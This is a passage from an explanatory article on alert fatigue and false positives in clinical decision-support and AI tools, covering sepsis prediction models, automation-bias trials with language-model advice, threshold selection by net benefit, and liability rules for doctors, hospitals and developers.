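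In an emergency-department study described by Pharmaceutical Press, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and reviewers thought most of their responses were right. A clinician who judged every alert correctly would have overridden 92.7% of them.

A high override rate also doesn't prove that doctors are choosing well. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are real. A careful doctor overrides the 90 false ones and catches all 10 real problems. An exhausted doctor who overrides 90 at random catches one on average. The hospital's records would show a 90% override rate for both doctors.

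To tell the two apart, someone has to judge whether each override was appropriate, and researchers seldom report this. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one review gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it measured fatigue by the number of alerts. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a review of the wider literature on clinical alarms, also calls for standard definitions and measures.

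Ray and colleagues use an earlier study of prescribing alerts to show how override rates can mislead. Doctors in that study made the most inappropriate overrides on drug-interaction alerts, yet they overrode some other types of alert more often. If fatigue were the cause, doctors would probably ignore every type at a similar rate. They may instead have underestimated how dangerous the interactions were. A hospital that responded by removing drug-interaction alerts could make matters worse, and stating the danger more clearly might work better.

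Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of alerts that get an appropriate response, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. This is a better measure than the override rate, although they have not yet tested it. It also needs a baseline from before the fatigue set in, which a hospital may not have if its system produced too many alerts from the first day.

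One large academic hospital, also described in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, seems to have been in that position. Its new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which left about four that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75%, to about 12 per admission. If the redesign kept the four that mattered, they made up one alert in three instead of one in twelve.

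Prescribing alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them, because one they heed may prevent a serious mistake. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* cites studies in which decision-support systems were associated with up to 81% fewer medication errors among hospital inpatients.

### Sepsis alerts that flag many patients and still miss many

A model can flag many patients and still miss most cases, as the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model did. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It therefore caught 33% of the cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its PPV).

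Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did less than twice as well as chance. Many of the patients it caught were already getting treatment, and only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

These results were much worse than Epic's own. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone. The Michigan team thought that definition was too imprecise to help doctors or patients.

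Epic released a second version in 2022. The table compares the Michigan study with two 2026 evaluations of the second version. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, and Tuttle and colleagues used a threshold of 25. The share of patients flagged by the second version is an estimate based on the published sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

| Version and hospitals | Patients flagged | Sepsis cases missed | Flags that were false |
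|---|---|---|---|
| First, Michigan | 18% | 67% | 88% |
| Second, Michigan | 19% | 40% | 87% |
| Second, Oregon | 15% | 40% | 74% |
| Second, Emory (Georgia) | 8% | 40% | 75% |
| Second, MetroHealth (Ohio) | 5% | 40% | 80% |
| Second, Tufts (Massachusetts) | 14% | 38% | 86% |

The second version did clearly better when Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. At 60% sensitivity, its PPV was 13 to 26%, compared with 7 to 14% for the first. But it still flagged about one patient in five at Michigan and one in seven at Tufts, and most of those patients never developed sepsis. The Michigan rows are not directly comparable because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

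The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the hospital's cases. Their doctors had probably suspected sepsis already, since the definition of a case includes an order for cultures and treatment with antibiotics, so these misses matter less.

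The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

Muting repeat alerts can reduce this load. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining alerts were still false. But at Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute lowered the model's hour-by-hour AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. They think that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, mute the later alerts that would have been useful. If so, false alerts had made the tool less useful before any clinician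 tired of them.

### Whether sepsis alerts help patients anyway

The strongest evidence that imperfect alerts can help comes from SCREEN, a trial on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia that Arabi and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025. Its alert used a simple rule instead of machine learning, and fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. According to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, the software ran silently on every ward at first, and the wards then switched to visible alerts in random order. The trial included 60,055 admissions.

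After adjustment for ward and time period, patients on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. Without adjustment there was no benefit, since 3.2% of patients died with alerts and 3.1% without. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, because the trial ran during the pandemic and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. But the result depends heavily on whether the statistical model correctly accounted for such changes.

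The alerts also seem to have had downsides. More patients started dialysis (4.5% versus 3.6%), and more were infected with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can take hold after antibiotics. There were also more emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped.

About 15% of patients on the alert wards triggered an alert, a share similar to that for Epic's second version at Tufts. Both nurses and doctors acknowledged the alert for more than 70% of alerted patients, but acknowledging it takes only a click, so it doesn't prove that anyone checked the patient carefully. Doctors ordered fluids within 12 hours for 14.4% of alerted patients, compared with 6.8% when the alert was silent, which suggests that some clinicians acted on the alerts.

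In a smaller randomised trial at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46 (*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 2026).

The evidence that the Epic model itself has saved lives is weaker. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared a health system's patients before and after its doctors could see the alerts. In the first four months with alerts, 1.21% of inpatients died, while a statistical model based on earlier patients had predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, which is evidence against the worry that false alerts lead to overtreatment. But a third fewer deaths among all inpatients would be a remarkably large effect for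 one alert. The share of patients with sepsis also fell, so the patients or other parts of their care had probably changed.

A randomised trial of two new scores may give a better answer. The University of Maryland, Baltimore started it in February 2026 and plans to include 150,000 patients. One score predicts sepsis within the next four hours, and the other predicts events such as cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care.

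### Trained physicians who followed wrong advice

Sepsis alerts are wrong so often that clinicians have good reason to doubt them. A language model's diagnosis is more likely to be right and comes with a fluent explanation, so the greater danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, tested whether training protects doctors from this bias.

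The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half were offered the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients.

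Assessors scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

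The effect of each error was probably larger than 14 points, because only half of the cases contained one. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

However, the trial doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without AI. The comparison group received correct advice, which probably raised its scores. The other group received wrong advice for three patients, so even a physician who rejected every error went without that help and might have scored lower. To measure automation bias alone, the researchers would have needed a third group with no AI suggestions.

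In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), the researchers then tested a way to make physicians more selective. All 72 physicians were offered ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions for six patients, with serious errors in the suggestions for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate the model usually was and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

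Physicians can therefore check AI advice better if they know which parts are doubtful. But a red traffic light is also an alert, and it would presumably lose its effect if the rating models gave one to almost every suggestion.

### When the more sensitive tool finds less

A simple calculation shows how lost attention can cancel a gain in sensitivity. It concerns only findings that the doctor would not notice without the tool. The share of these that the doctor catches is

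findings caught = tool's sensitivity × chance that a true flag gets a proper check

A proper check here is one in which the doctor recognises the finding. The table applies this definition to 100 such findings among 10,000 cases, using the same detector as before. The two probabilities of a proper check are invented.

| | 90% sensitivity | 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Flags to check | 1,194 | 4,366 |
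| Real findings flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Chance of a proper check | 85% | 70% |
| Real findings caught | 77 | 69 |

The more sensitive setting flags nine more real findings, but the doctors catch about seven fewer and have more than three times as many flags to check.

The 99% sensitivity setting leads to fewer caught cases than the 90% setting if the chance that a doctor properly checks a true flag falls by more than about 9% in relative terms (90 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.91). If doctors properly check 85% of true flags at 90% sensitivity, for example, they must properly check at least 77% at 99% to catch as many cases. The margin is smaller between 95% and 99% sensitivity. That change more than doubles the number of flags, and a relative fall of just over 4% cancels its benefit.

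The calculation may even make the higher setting look better than it is. The nine extra findings have the lowest scores, so they may be harder for doctors to recognise too. If doctors still recognised 85% of the first 90 but only 40% of the extra nine, the higher setting would add fewer than four findings, even with no drop in doctors' attention.

The difference shrinks when doctors find many cases by themselves. If they would notice half of all findings without the tool, they would catch about 88 in 100 at the lower setting and 85 at the higher one. For head CT, where radiologists already find nearly every bleed, the difference would almost disappear. The calculation matters most for findings that are easy to overlook, such as a very small cancer.

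The 85% and 70% figures may not be typical. The actual drop in attention could be much smaller, especially if most of the extra flags are easy to dismiss. A hospital could estimate its own figures by asking experts to re-examine a sample of the flags that doctors dismissed.

### What this means for rules on human oversight

Many rules for clinical AI rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In the United States, the FDA exempts some decision-support software only if a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article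 26, organisations that use such systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before they go on sale. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the oversight duty for these devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a check and no maximum number of flags. A developer could provide a clear display, a button to reject each flag and a warning about automation bias, and still sell a tool that leaves doctors 20 seconds per flag. The word "effectively" gives a regulator some basis to object to such a tool, but the regulator would need evidence about both the tool's accuracy and what doctors do with the flags. Training alone may not solve the problem, since the physicians in Pakistan had 20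 hours of it and still did much worse when the advice was wrong.

Critics of such rules argue that a reviewer without enough time is blamed without having control. The radiologist's name is on the report, even though the radiologist did not choose the threshold, the number of scans or the number of colleagues on the shift. Mock jurors were also harsher on a radiologist who had dismissed a correct flag. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for the software. In a European survey cited by Parikh and Lexa, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving an AI system, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share responsibility. Parikh and Lexa add that some radiologists now write in their reports why they disagreed with a false flag, which protects them but slows their work further.

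Defenders of human review can reply that an imperfect check is still much better than none. In the example above, hurried doctors caught 69 findings they would have missed without the tool. They would also dismiss most of the 4,267 false flags, each of which could otherwise lead to an unnecessary test or treatment. If hospitals removed the reviewer, patients would lose both benefits.

This is a good reason to keep the reviewer, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about blame. If a check catches 70% of the real findings, a hospital that sets the workload can predict that doctors will miss the other 30%, so it would be unfair to treat each miss as one doctor's carelessness. The argument also doesn't justify the number of flags, because a hospital can usually choose to have doctors check fewer flags more carefully instead of rushing through many.

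## Ways to reduce the review load without missing more

A hospital can always reduce flags by raising a tool's threshold, but the same detector will then miss more patients. Other remedies are meant to avoid that trade-off. A second model can check the flags before a doctor sees them, software can take over scans that are almost certainly normal, and a change in the law might make doctors less afraid to dismiss a flag. The threshold still comes first because it determines how much work the other remedies have to remove.

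### Choosing a threshold by net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false flags on one scale, so that a hospital can compare thresholds directly:

net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × p_t ÷ (1 − p_t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false flags among n cases, and p_t is the lowest probability of disease at which a check is worthwhile. The fraction p_t ÷ (1 − p_t) is called the threshold odds. If a miss is as bad as 100 false flags, the threshold odds are 1 to 100, and each false flag cancels a hundredth of a true one.

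The table applies the formula to the example with 10,000 cases, 100 of them diseased. The results are multiplied by 10,000, so a value of 79 represents the same benefit as finding 79 diseased patients with no false flags.

| Setting | True flags | False flags | Miss as bad as 100 false flags | As bad as 300 | As bad as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity | 90 | 1,104 | **79.0** | 86.3 | 88.9 |
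| 95% sensitivity | 95 | 1,943 | 75.6 | **88.5** | 93.1 |
| 99% sensitivity | 99 | 4,267 | 56.3 | 84.8 | **94.7** |
| Flag everyone | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0 | 67.0 | 90.1 |

Each setting is best in one column, so choosing between them requires deciding how bad a miss is. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false flags, the 99% setting beats the 95% setting by the equivalent of fewer than two patients in 10,000. If it is only as bad as 100, the 99% setting is worse than the 90% setting by the equivalent of about 23 patients in 10,000.

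The threshold odds should include the doctor's time spent on each false flag, which is easy to leave out, as well as the harm to patients from needless tests. Suppose a hospital judges a miss to be as bad as 300 false flags when it counts only that harm, and would spend up to five hours of doctors' time to find one more patient. At 1 minute 14 seconds per flag, a doctor can dismiss about 243 false flags in five hours. Going from 90% to 95% sensitivity adds 168 false flags for each extra patient found, which looks acceptable by either standard alone. But each false flag both causes harm and takes time, so it counts as 1/300 + 1/243, or about 1/134 of a miss. The 168 added false flags therefore outweigh finding one more patient, and the 90% setting is best.

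A limit on how many flags doctors can check changes the choice of setting more abruptly. If the 10,000 cases arrive over 100 days, the three settings produce about 12, 20 and 44 flags a day. Suppose the doctors have time to check 15 a day properly. A threshold that produced 15 flags a day would catch about 92 of the 100 patients. If the hospital used the 99% setting instead and the doctors checked 15 of each day's 44 flags in no particular order, they would find only about 34 of those patients.

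The hospital could enforce such a limit strictly by showing only the 15 highest scores each day. That would be risky when several sick patients arrive at once, because a patient's chance of getting a flag would depend on who else was in the queue. A fixed threshold that averages 15 flags a day avoids this, provided someone can review the extra flags on busy days. Neither version removes the legal risk, because the software still has a score for the patient just below the cutoff, and in court that score might look much like a flag the hospital chose to ignore.

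### Filtering flags with a second model

A second model can examine each flag and remove those that look false. Suppose this filter keeps 98% of the true flags and removes 70% of the false ones in the 10,000-case example at 99% sensitivity. That leaves 97 of the 99 true flags and about 1,280 of the 4,267 false ones. Doctors then check roughly as many flags as at the 90% setting, but those flags include seven more real findings.

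A filter is useful only if it removes more false flags than raising the threshold would, while catching as many patients. With the same detector, a threshold that caught 97 patients would leave about 2,650 false flags. The filter roughly halves that number because it uses information the detector did not have.

If the two models make the same mistakes, most of this advantage disappears. Both can mistake calcium in the falx for blood, especially if they learned from similar scans. Suppose both models make the same mistake on half of the false flags, and the filter removes 70% of the rest. About 2,770 false flags remain, slightly more than if the hospital had raised the threshold instead. The true cases that the filter wrongly removes may also be ones the detector nearly missed. Patients whom the detector finds only at its most sensitive setting have the faintest signs of disease, so a filter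 is likely to give them low scores too.

The aneurysm software described earlier used a second-stage filter to remove about a quarter of its false marks with almost no loss of sensitivity. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate method for medical notes, in which a language model checks and corrects its own findings. The model searches the notes of adults under 50 for a family history of bowel cancer and for six symptoms that can be signs of it, such as rectal bleeding. These symptoms are common and rarely mean cancer, so false positives could send many people for unnecessary colonoscopies.

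The model answers yes or no for each finding and quotes the text that supports a yes. A verifier then checks that the quotation is in the note and judges whether it supports that finding, concerns this patient and is still current. If the answer is no, the verifier searches the note for evidence of a yes. When an answer fails these checks, the model proposes a correction and the verifier checks it. If they still disagree after five rounds, the answer goes to a person.

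Hooman and colleagues tried this on 4,033 answers about 326 patients in Dallas, which a clinician had labelled by hand. PPV rose from 76.4% to 84.9%, while sensitivity fell only slightly, from 70.5% to 70.2%. These figures imply that false positives fell from about 153 to 88, while true positives fell by about two. The loop sent 367 answers for correction and only 61 (1.5% of the total) to a person.

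Few of the errors involved invented text. The verifier flagged the clinical meaning in 222 of the 367 answers, while only 8 had quotations with no basis in the note. In one case, the model labeled a patient as having abdominal pain but cited a real sentence from the note about bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. A doctor who saw that quotation might well have trusted the label, and software that checked only whether the words were in the note would have passed the answer.

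The 1.5% figure understates the remaining problem. About 297 final answers were still wrong, counting 209 missed findings and 88 false ones. Even if all 61 answers sent to a person were wrong, at least 236 errors passed through with no warning. The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the extraction, checking and correction, so the verifier may have misread some notes in the same way as the extractor. Using Ministral, a model from another company, did not remove most of the errors. PPV was slightly higher, at 86.1%, and sensitivity slightly lower, at 69.3%.

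Hooman and colleagues also tried to recover missed findings by rechecking 571 negative answers the model had been unsure about. Of these, 53 were real misses. Rechecking recovered 5 of them but added 35 false positives, so the trade-off between sensitivity and false positives returned. They describe the system as a way to extract information from past notes, not as a validated screening tool.

Some filters wait for later patient data instead of using a second model. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) looked for unusual treatment decisions in the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients. The software scored each decision by how rarely similar patients had received it, once using the patient's condition before the decision and once using the condition afterwards, and kept the lower score. For example, if 3% of patients with test results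 like yesterday's would have received a drug, but 40% of patients with results like today's would have, the scores are 0.97 and 0.60. The software keeps 0.60, which would probably be too low for an alert.

A panel of experts reviewed 222 of these alerts and judged between 25% and 66% of them useful, depending on the type of decision. The most unusual alerts were useful most often. However, the software updated its information on each patient only once a day, at 8 a.m., so alerts could be delayed. That may be soon enough for a forgotten prescription but not for sepsis.

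### Showing flags without interrupting

Flags that remain after filtering take less time to review if the doctor can see and dismiss them easily, and fewer clicks also leave fewer chances to overlook a finding. According to Hagland, the Cleveland radiologist Leonardo Bittencourt advised hospitals at the RSNA meeting to "let the radiologists stay inside PACS", the system in which they read scans. Bittencourt recommended adding a sortable "AI Findings" column to the list of waiting scans and extra images that show what triggered each flag.

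This advice comes from one hospital's experience, not from an experiment that compared displays. It also conflicts with the finding that mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan without AI. A radiologist who sees the column before opening a scan can't first read it without AI. A hospital could use the column to move urgent scans up the queue, and hide the marks until the radiologist has formed an opinion, but the radiologist would still know that the scan was flagged.

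Severity levels let a tool interrupt doctors only for the most important flags, as AI Consult did with its red pop-ups and yellow bells. A hospital could do the same with a numerical score. In the 10,000-case example, the hospital could run the tool at 99% sensitivity but show a red flag only for the 1,194 cases that the 90% setting would have flagged. The other 3,172 flags would be yellow and not interrupt anyone.

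The yellow flags would be almost useless. Only 9 of the patients flagged yellow, or about one in 350, would have the disease, compared with one in 100 of all patients. A yellow flag would therefore mean that a patient was less likely than average to have the disease, and doctors would be right to pay little attention to it. But if one of the nine patients came to harm, a lawyer could still point out that the software had flagged the scan. A hospital that expects nobody to act on a category of flags might do better to switch it off.

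The labels can also lose their meaning over time. Developers who fear blame for a miss have a reason to turn yellow flags red, just as they have a reason to lower a threshold. If most flags are red, the colour no longer helps a doctor decide what to check first.

A simpler method is to group marks that have the same cause. If a detector puts four marks on one streak caused by metal in a scan, the software can show them as a single item that the doctor dismisses once. This saves time only when the marks do share a cause. With four separate lumps in a lung, the doctor still has to look at each one, and dismissing them together could remove the mark on a cancer along with the marks on three harmless scars.

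### Letting AI clear normal scans

The remedies above reduce the work that flags create, but a hospital can save much more work by letting software clear some scans without anyone reading them. At 99% sensitivity, the detector in the 10,000-case example leaves 5,634 cases unflagged, and only one of those patients has the disease. Of the three settings, this one creates the most extra work if radiologists must read every case, but it cuts their reading by 56% if they read only the flagged cases.

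Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, made a similar comparison for radiology as a whole in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025), which estimates how 15 kinds of AI might change radiologists' hours in the United States over five years. For tools that mark abnormalities, the central estimate was a 5% saving in reading time on X-rays and none on other scans, where the effect could range from 5% less time to 5% more. The estimated saving from letting AI clear normal scans was far larger, at 50% for mammograms and 40% for X-rays. Those estimates are based on studies in which software identified up to half of screening mammograms, and up to 40% of outpatient X-rays, as almost certainly normal.

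Langlotz relied on personal judgement where published evidence was missing, and the estimates for clearance are probably too high because normal scans take less time to read than abnormal ones. At the average reading times from the German breast-screening study, a service that let software clear half of its mammograms would save only about 37% of the reading time.

The main medical objection to letting software clear mammograms without a radiologist is that it would wrongly clear some cancers. The German radiologists found 20 cancers among the mammograms tagged normal, and nobody would have found these at that screening if the tag had replaced the radiologists. MASAI, the best trial evidence, does not settle the question, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A fair comparison would also count the cancers radiologists miss when they hurry through thousands of normal images,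 and check whether the time saved led to better readings of the rest.

Clearance also means that no radiologist signs the report. If the software missed a cancer, the patient could not accuse a radiologist of carelessness and would have to sue the hospital for relying on the software or the developer for supplying it. Under the European Union's new rules, the developer of a defective tool could be liable, but American courts have hesitated to treat software as a product. Langlotz expects "significant resistance" to clearance, and some of it comes from doctors' organisations. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, insists that people must stay in the loop and that AI cannot replace them.

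A model law from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would address the lack of a doctor's sign-off by licensing the AI company itself as a healthcare provider. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the company could offer services in which AI diagnoses or treats patients with no human supervision of each case. The law would recognise a provider–patient relationship between the company and anyone who relied on it. In malpractice law, a duty of care usually arises from that relationship, so the patient would at least be able to sue the company.

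The company would first get a provisional licence for two years, and would move on from it once it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". But if the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Patients would then depend on the company's word about its accuracy when the state knew least about it. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions this year, and neither passed.

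If a company were solely responsible for every scan it cleared, it would have a strong reason to clear fewer of them. Radiologists would then probably have more to review. With the chest X-ray software described earlier, the more cautious setting more than halved the share of films that radiologists could skip.

### Running the tool silently first

Hospitals can't make any of these choices from the maker's figures alone, because PPV depends on how common the disease is at each hospital. Hagland reports a similar warning from Stacy O'Connor, a radiologist at the University of Rochester. FDA authorisation covers a device and its intended use, but a department still has to find out how the device affects its own patients, reading lists and waiting times.

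A hospital can start by running the tool silently. The software scores every scan, but radiologists work as usual without seeing the flags. Staff later compare the flags with the signed reports and any later diagnoses. If a hospital did this for a month with 3,000 scans, using the detector from the 10,000-case example set at 90% sensitivity, it would expect about 358 flags, or four per eight-hour shift, and 27 of them would be real.

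A month-long test would measure PPV fairly precisely, at 7.5% give or take about three percentage points, but not sensitivity. Only 30 patients would have the disease, so if the tool caught 27 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. A hospital that raised the threshold after such a test would know how many flags it had removed, but not how many real findings it had lost. The American hospital that withdrew its detector of blocked arteries had tested it on only two patients with a blockage, far too few to judge what it might miss. Hospitals that pool their results can collect enough cases of the disease sooner.

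A silent run cannot measure how long each flag takes to check, or whether doctors act on it. To measure these, the hospital has to show doctors the flags, preferably on a random half of the scans. It can then calculate the review time for each finding that changed a patient's care. At 1 minute 14 seconds each, 358 flags take a little over seven hours to check. If radiologists would have found 24 of the 27 real cases anyway, that is about two and a half hours for each of the other three, which may be worthwhile. If they would have found 26, it is more than seven hours for one additional case. The PPV is the same in both cases, so a hospital that tracked only PPV would miss this difference.

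If these results show that most false flags have one cause, such as calcium in the falx, the developer may be able to fix it. If they have many causes, the hospital can raise the threshold or add a filter. If hardly any flags changed a patient's care, the hospital should withdraw the tool, however accurate it is.

Silent testing raises an ethical problem, because the software will sometimes flag a bleed that the radiologist missed. In Penda's trial, a patient died after a visit during which the silent software had logged several red alerts. If a hospital leaves the results unread for a month, it may have to explain to a family why nobody looked at a warning. It can instead ask someone to review disagreements on the same day, which makes the test less silent but protects patients.

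Hospitals and developers also disagree about who should do this work after a purchase. Bettelheim (2026) reported in November, in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because opaque software makes flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. But only the hospital can measure how much time its doctors spend on review. In June, the AMA adopted a policy to work with regulators, developers and specialty societies on standards for evaluating and validating decision-support tools. These standards would help more if they included review time.

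### Protecting doctors from liability

Even a well-tuned tool will produce some flags that doctors check mainly for fear of being sued. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes the mock-jury experiments and the AMA's campaign to change the law. In its 2023 principles, the AMA had already argued for limits on doctors' liability when they use AI. In October 2026 it went further with a framework that divides responsibility between doctors, developers and health systems. The AMA presents this as a call for "clear accountability to protect patients".

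In November it asked for federal and state laws to put these ideas into practice. Bettelheim reports that the laws would protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

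The AMA gives the example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. It seems unfair to hold the doctor responsible if they have no way to check what the system used, but an Alabama case shows how current law can do so. After a patient died, the family sued over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, and the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the October framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a customer pay when someone sues the vendor.

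Such a shield would probably do little to reduce the review load. It would protect doctors when the AI was wrong, but the radiologists in the teleradiology survey felt vulnerable about overriding it, and overriding is dangerous when the AI was right. In that case, the doctor's decision, rather than the product, harmed the patient. The shield would also cover only doctors who use the tool "as intended". If the instructions tell them to review every flag, the shield would give them one more reason to keep checking.

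A safe harbour for documented overrides would address the problem more directly. A doctor who opened a flag, examined the place it marked and recorded a reasonable clinical explanation for overriding it would not be liable merely because the flag turned out to be right. In the earlier example of McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a penalty equivalent to 50 unnecessary tests lowered the chance of disease at which a doctor orders a test from 2% to 1%. If a safe harbour cut the penalty to 10 tests, that threshold would rise to about 1.7%, and doctors would order fewer defensive tests.

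But the rule would only reduce the number of tests. Doctors would still have to check as many flags, and they would have to write more. At 20 seconds per explanation, recording reasons for all 4,267 false flags at the 99% setting would take about 24 hours. Software could offer a menu of standard reasons, but doctors might then choose "calcium" without looking at the scan, and a court couldn't easily tell whether they had looked. The rule works best when there are few flags, so choosing a better threshold would help more.

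Disclosing error rates might help without any new protection, since it made mock jurors more lenient in the brain-bleed case. But the rates have to come from patients like those the radiologist sees. If a developer quotes the PPV from a test set in which half the patients were sick, the jury will think the tool's flags are nearly always right, and the radiologist will look more careless. A hospital that has run the tool silently can give the jury its own figure, but this may hurt the hospital if jurors ask why it kept using a tool whose flags it knew were wrong four times out of five.

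### Who pays if doctors don't

A shield could make care worse, because doctors who cannot be sued for following a tool's advice have less reason to check it. The physicians in Pakistan already did worse when the advice was wrong, even though they knew someone would be scoring their answers. A law could limit this risk by protecting only doctors who can show they checked the advice independently, but that would bring back much of the work the shield was meant to save.

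Patients could also lose their only route to compensation if the law protects the doctor and a licence agreement protects the developer, as in Alabama. The AMA demands that developers carry insurance, but insurance pays only when someone is liable. If a legislature shielded doctors without making developers or hospitals clearly responsible, patients would be worse off than they are now. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. If so, this gap in liability may narrow without legislation, but the Alabama decision suggests that patients can't count on it.

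The public may be slower than the courts to change its mind about who is liable. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who reported that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to the belief that the person using the technology controls it.

Laws that moved more of the liability for misses to developers could also increase the number of flags, because a developer that pays for misses but not for review time has reason to lower the threshold for flagging a scan. A contract could offset that incentive by reducing the developer's fee whenever the tool raises more than an agreed number of false flags per 1,000 scans. The reduction would have to be modest, because a developer that lost too much money on false flags would raise the threshold, and the tool would miss more patients.

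It may be better to place much of the liability on hospitals. A hospital already pays for the time its doctors spend on false flags. If it also had to pay when its tool and staffing led to a miss, it would bear both of the costs that the threshold is supposed to balance. The AMA's proposal would partly do this by making health systems responsible for products they require doctors to use. Hospitals would also need to be able to change the threshold, which some products still don't allow.
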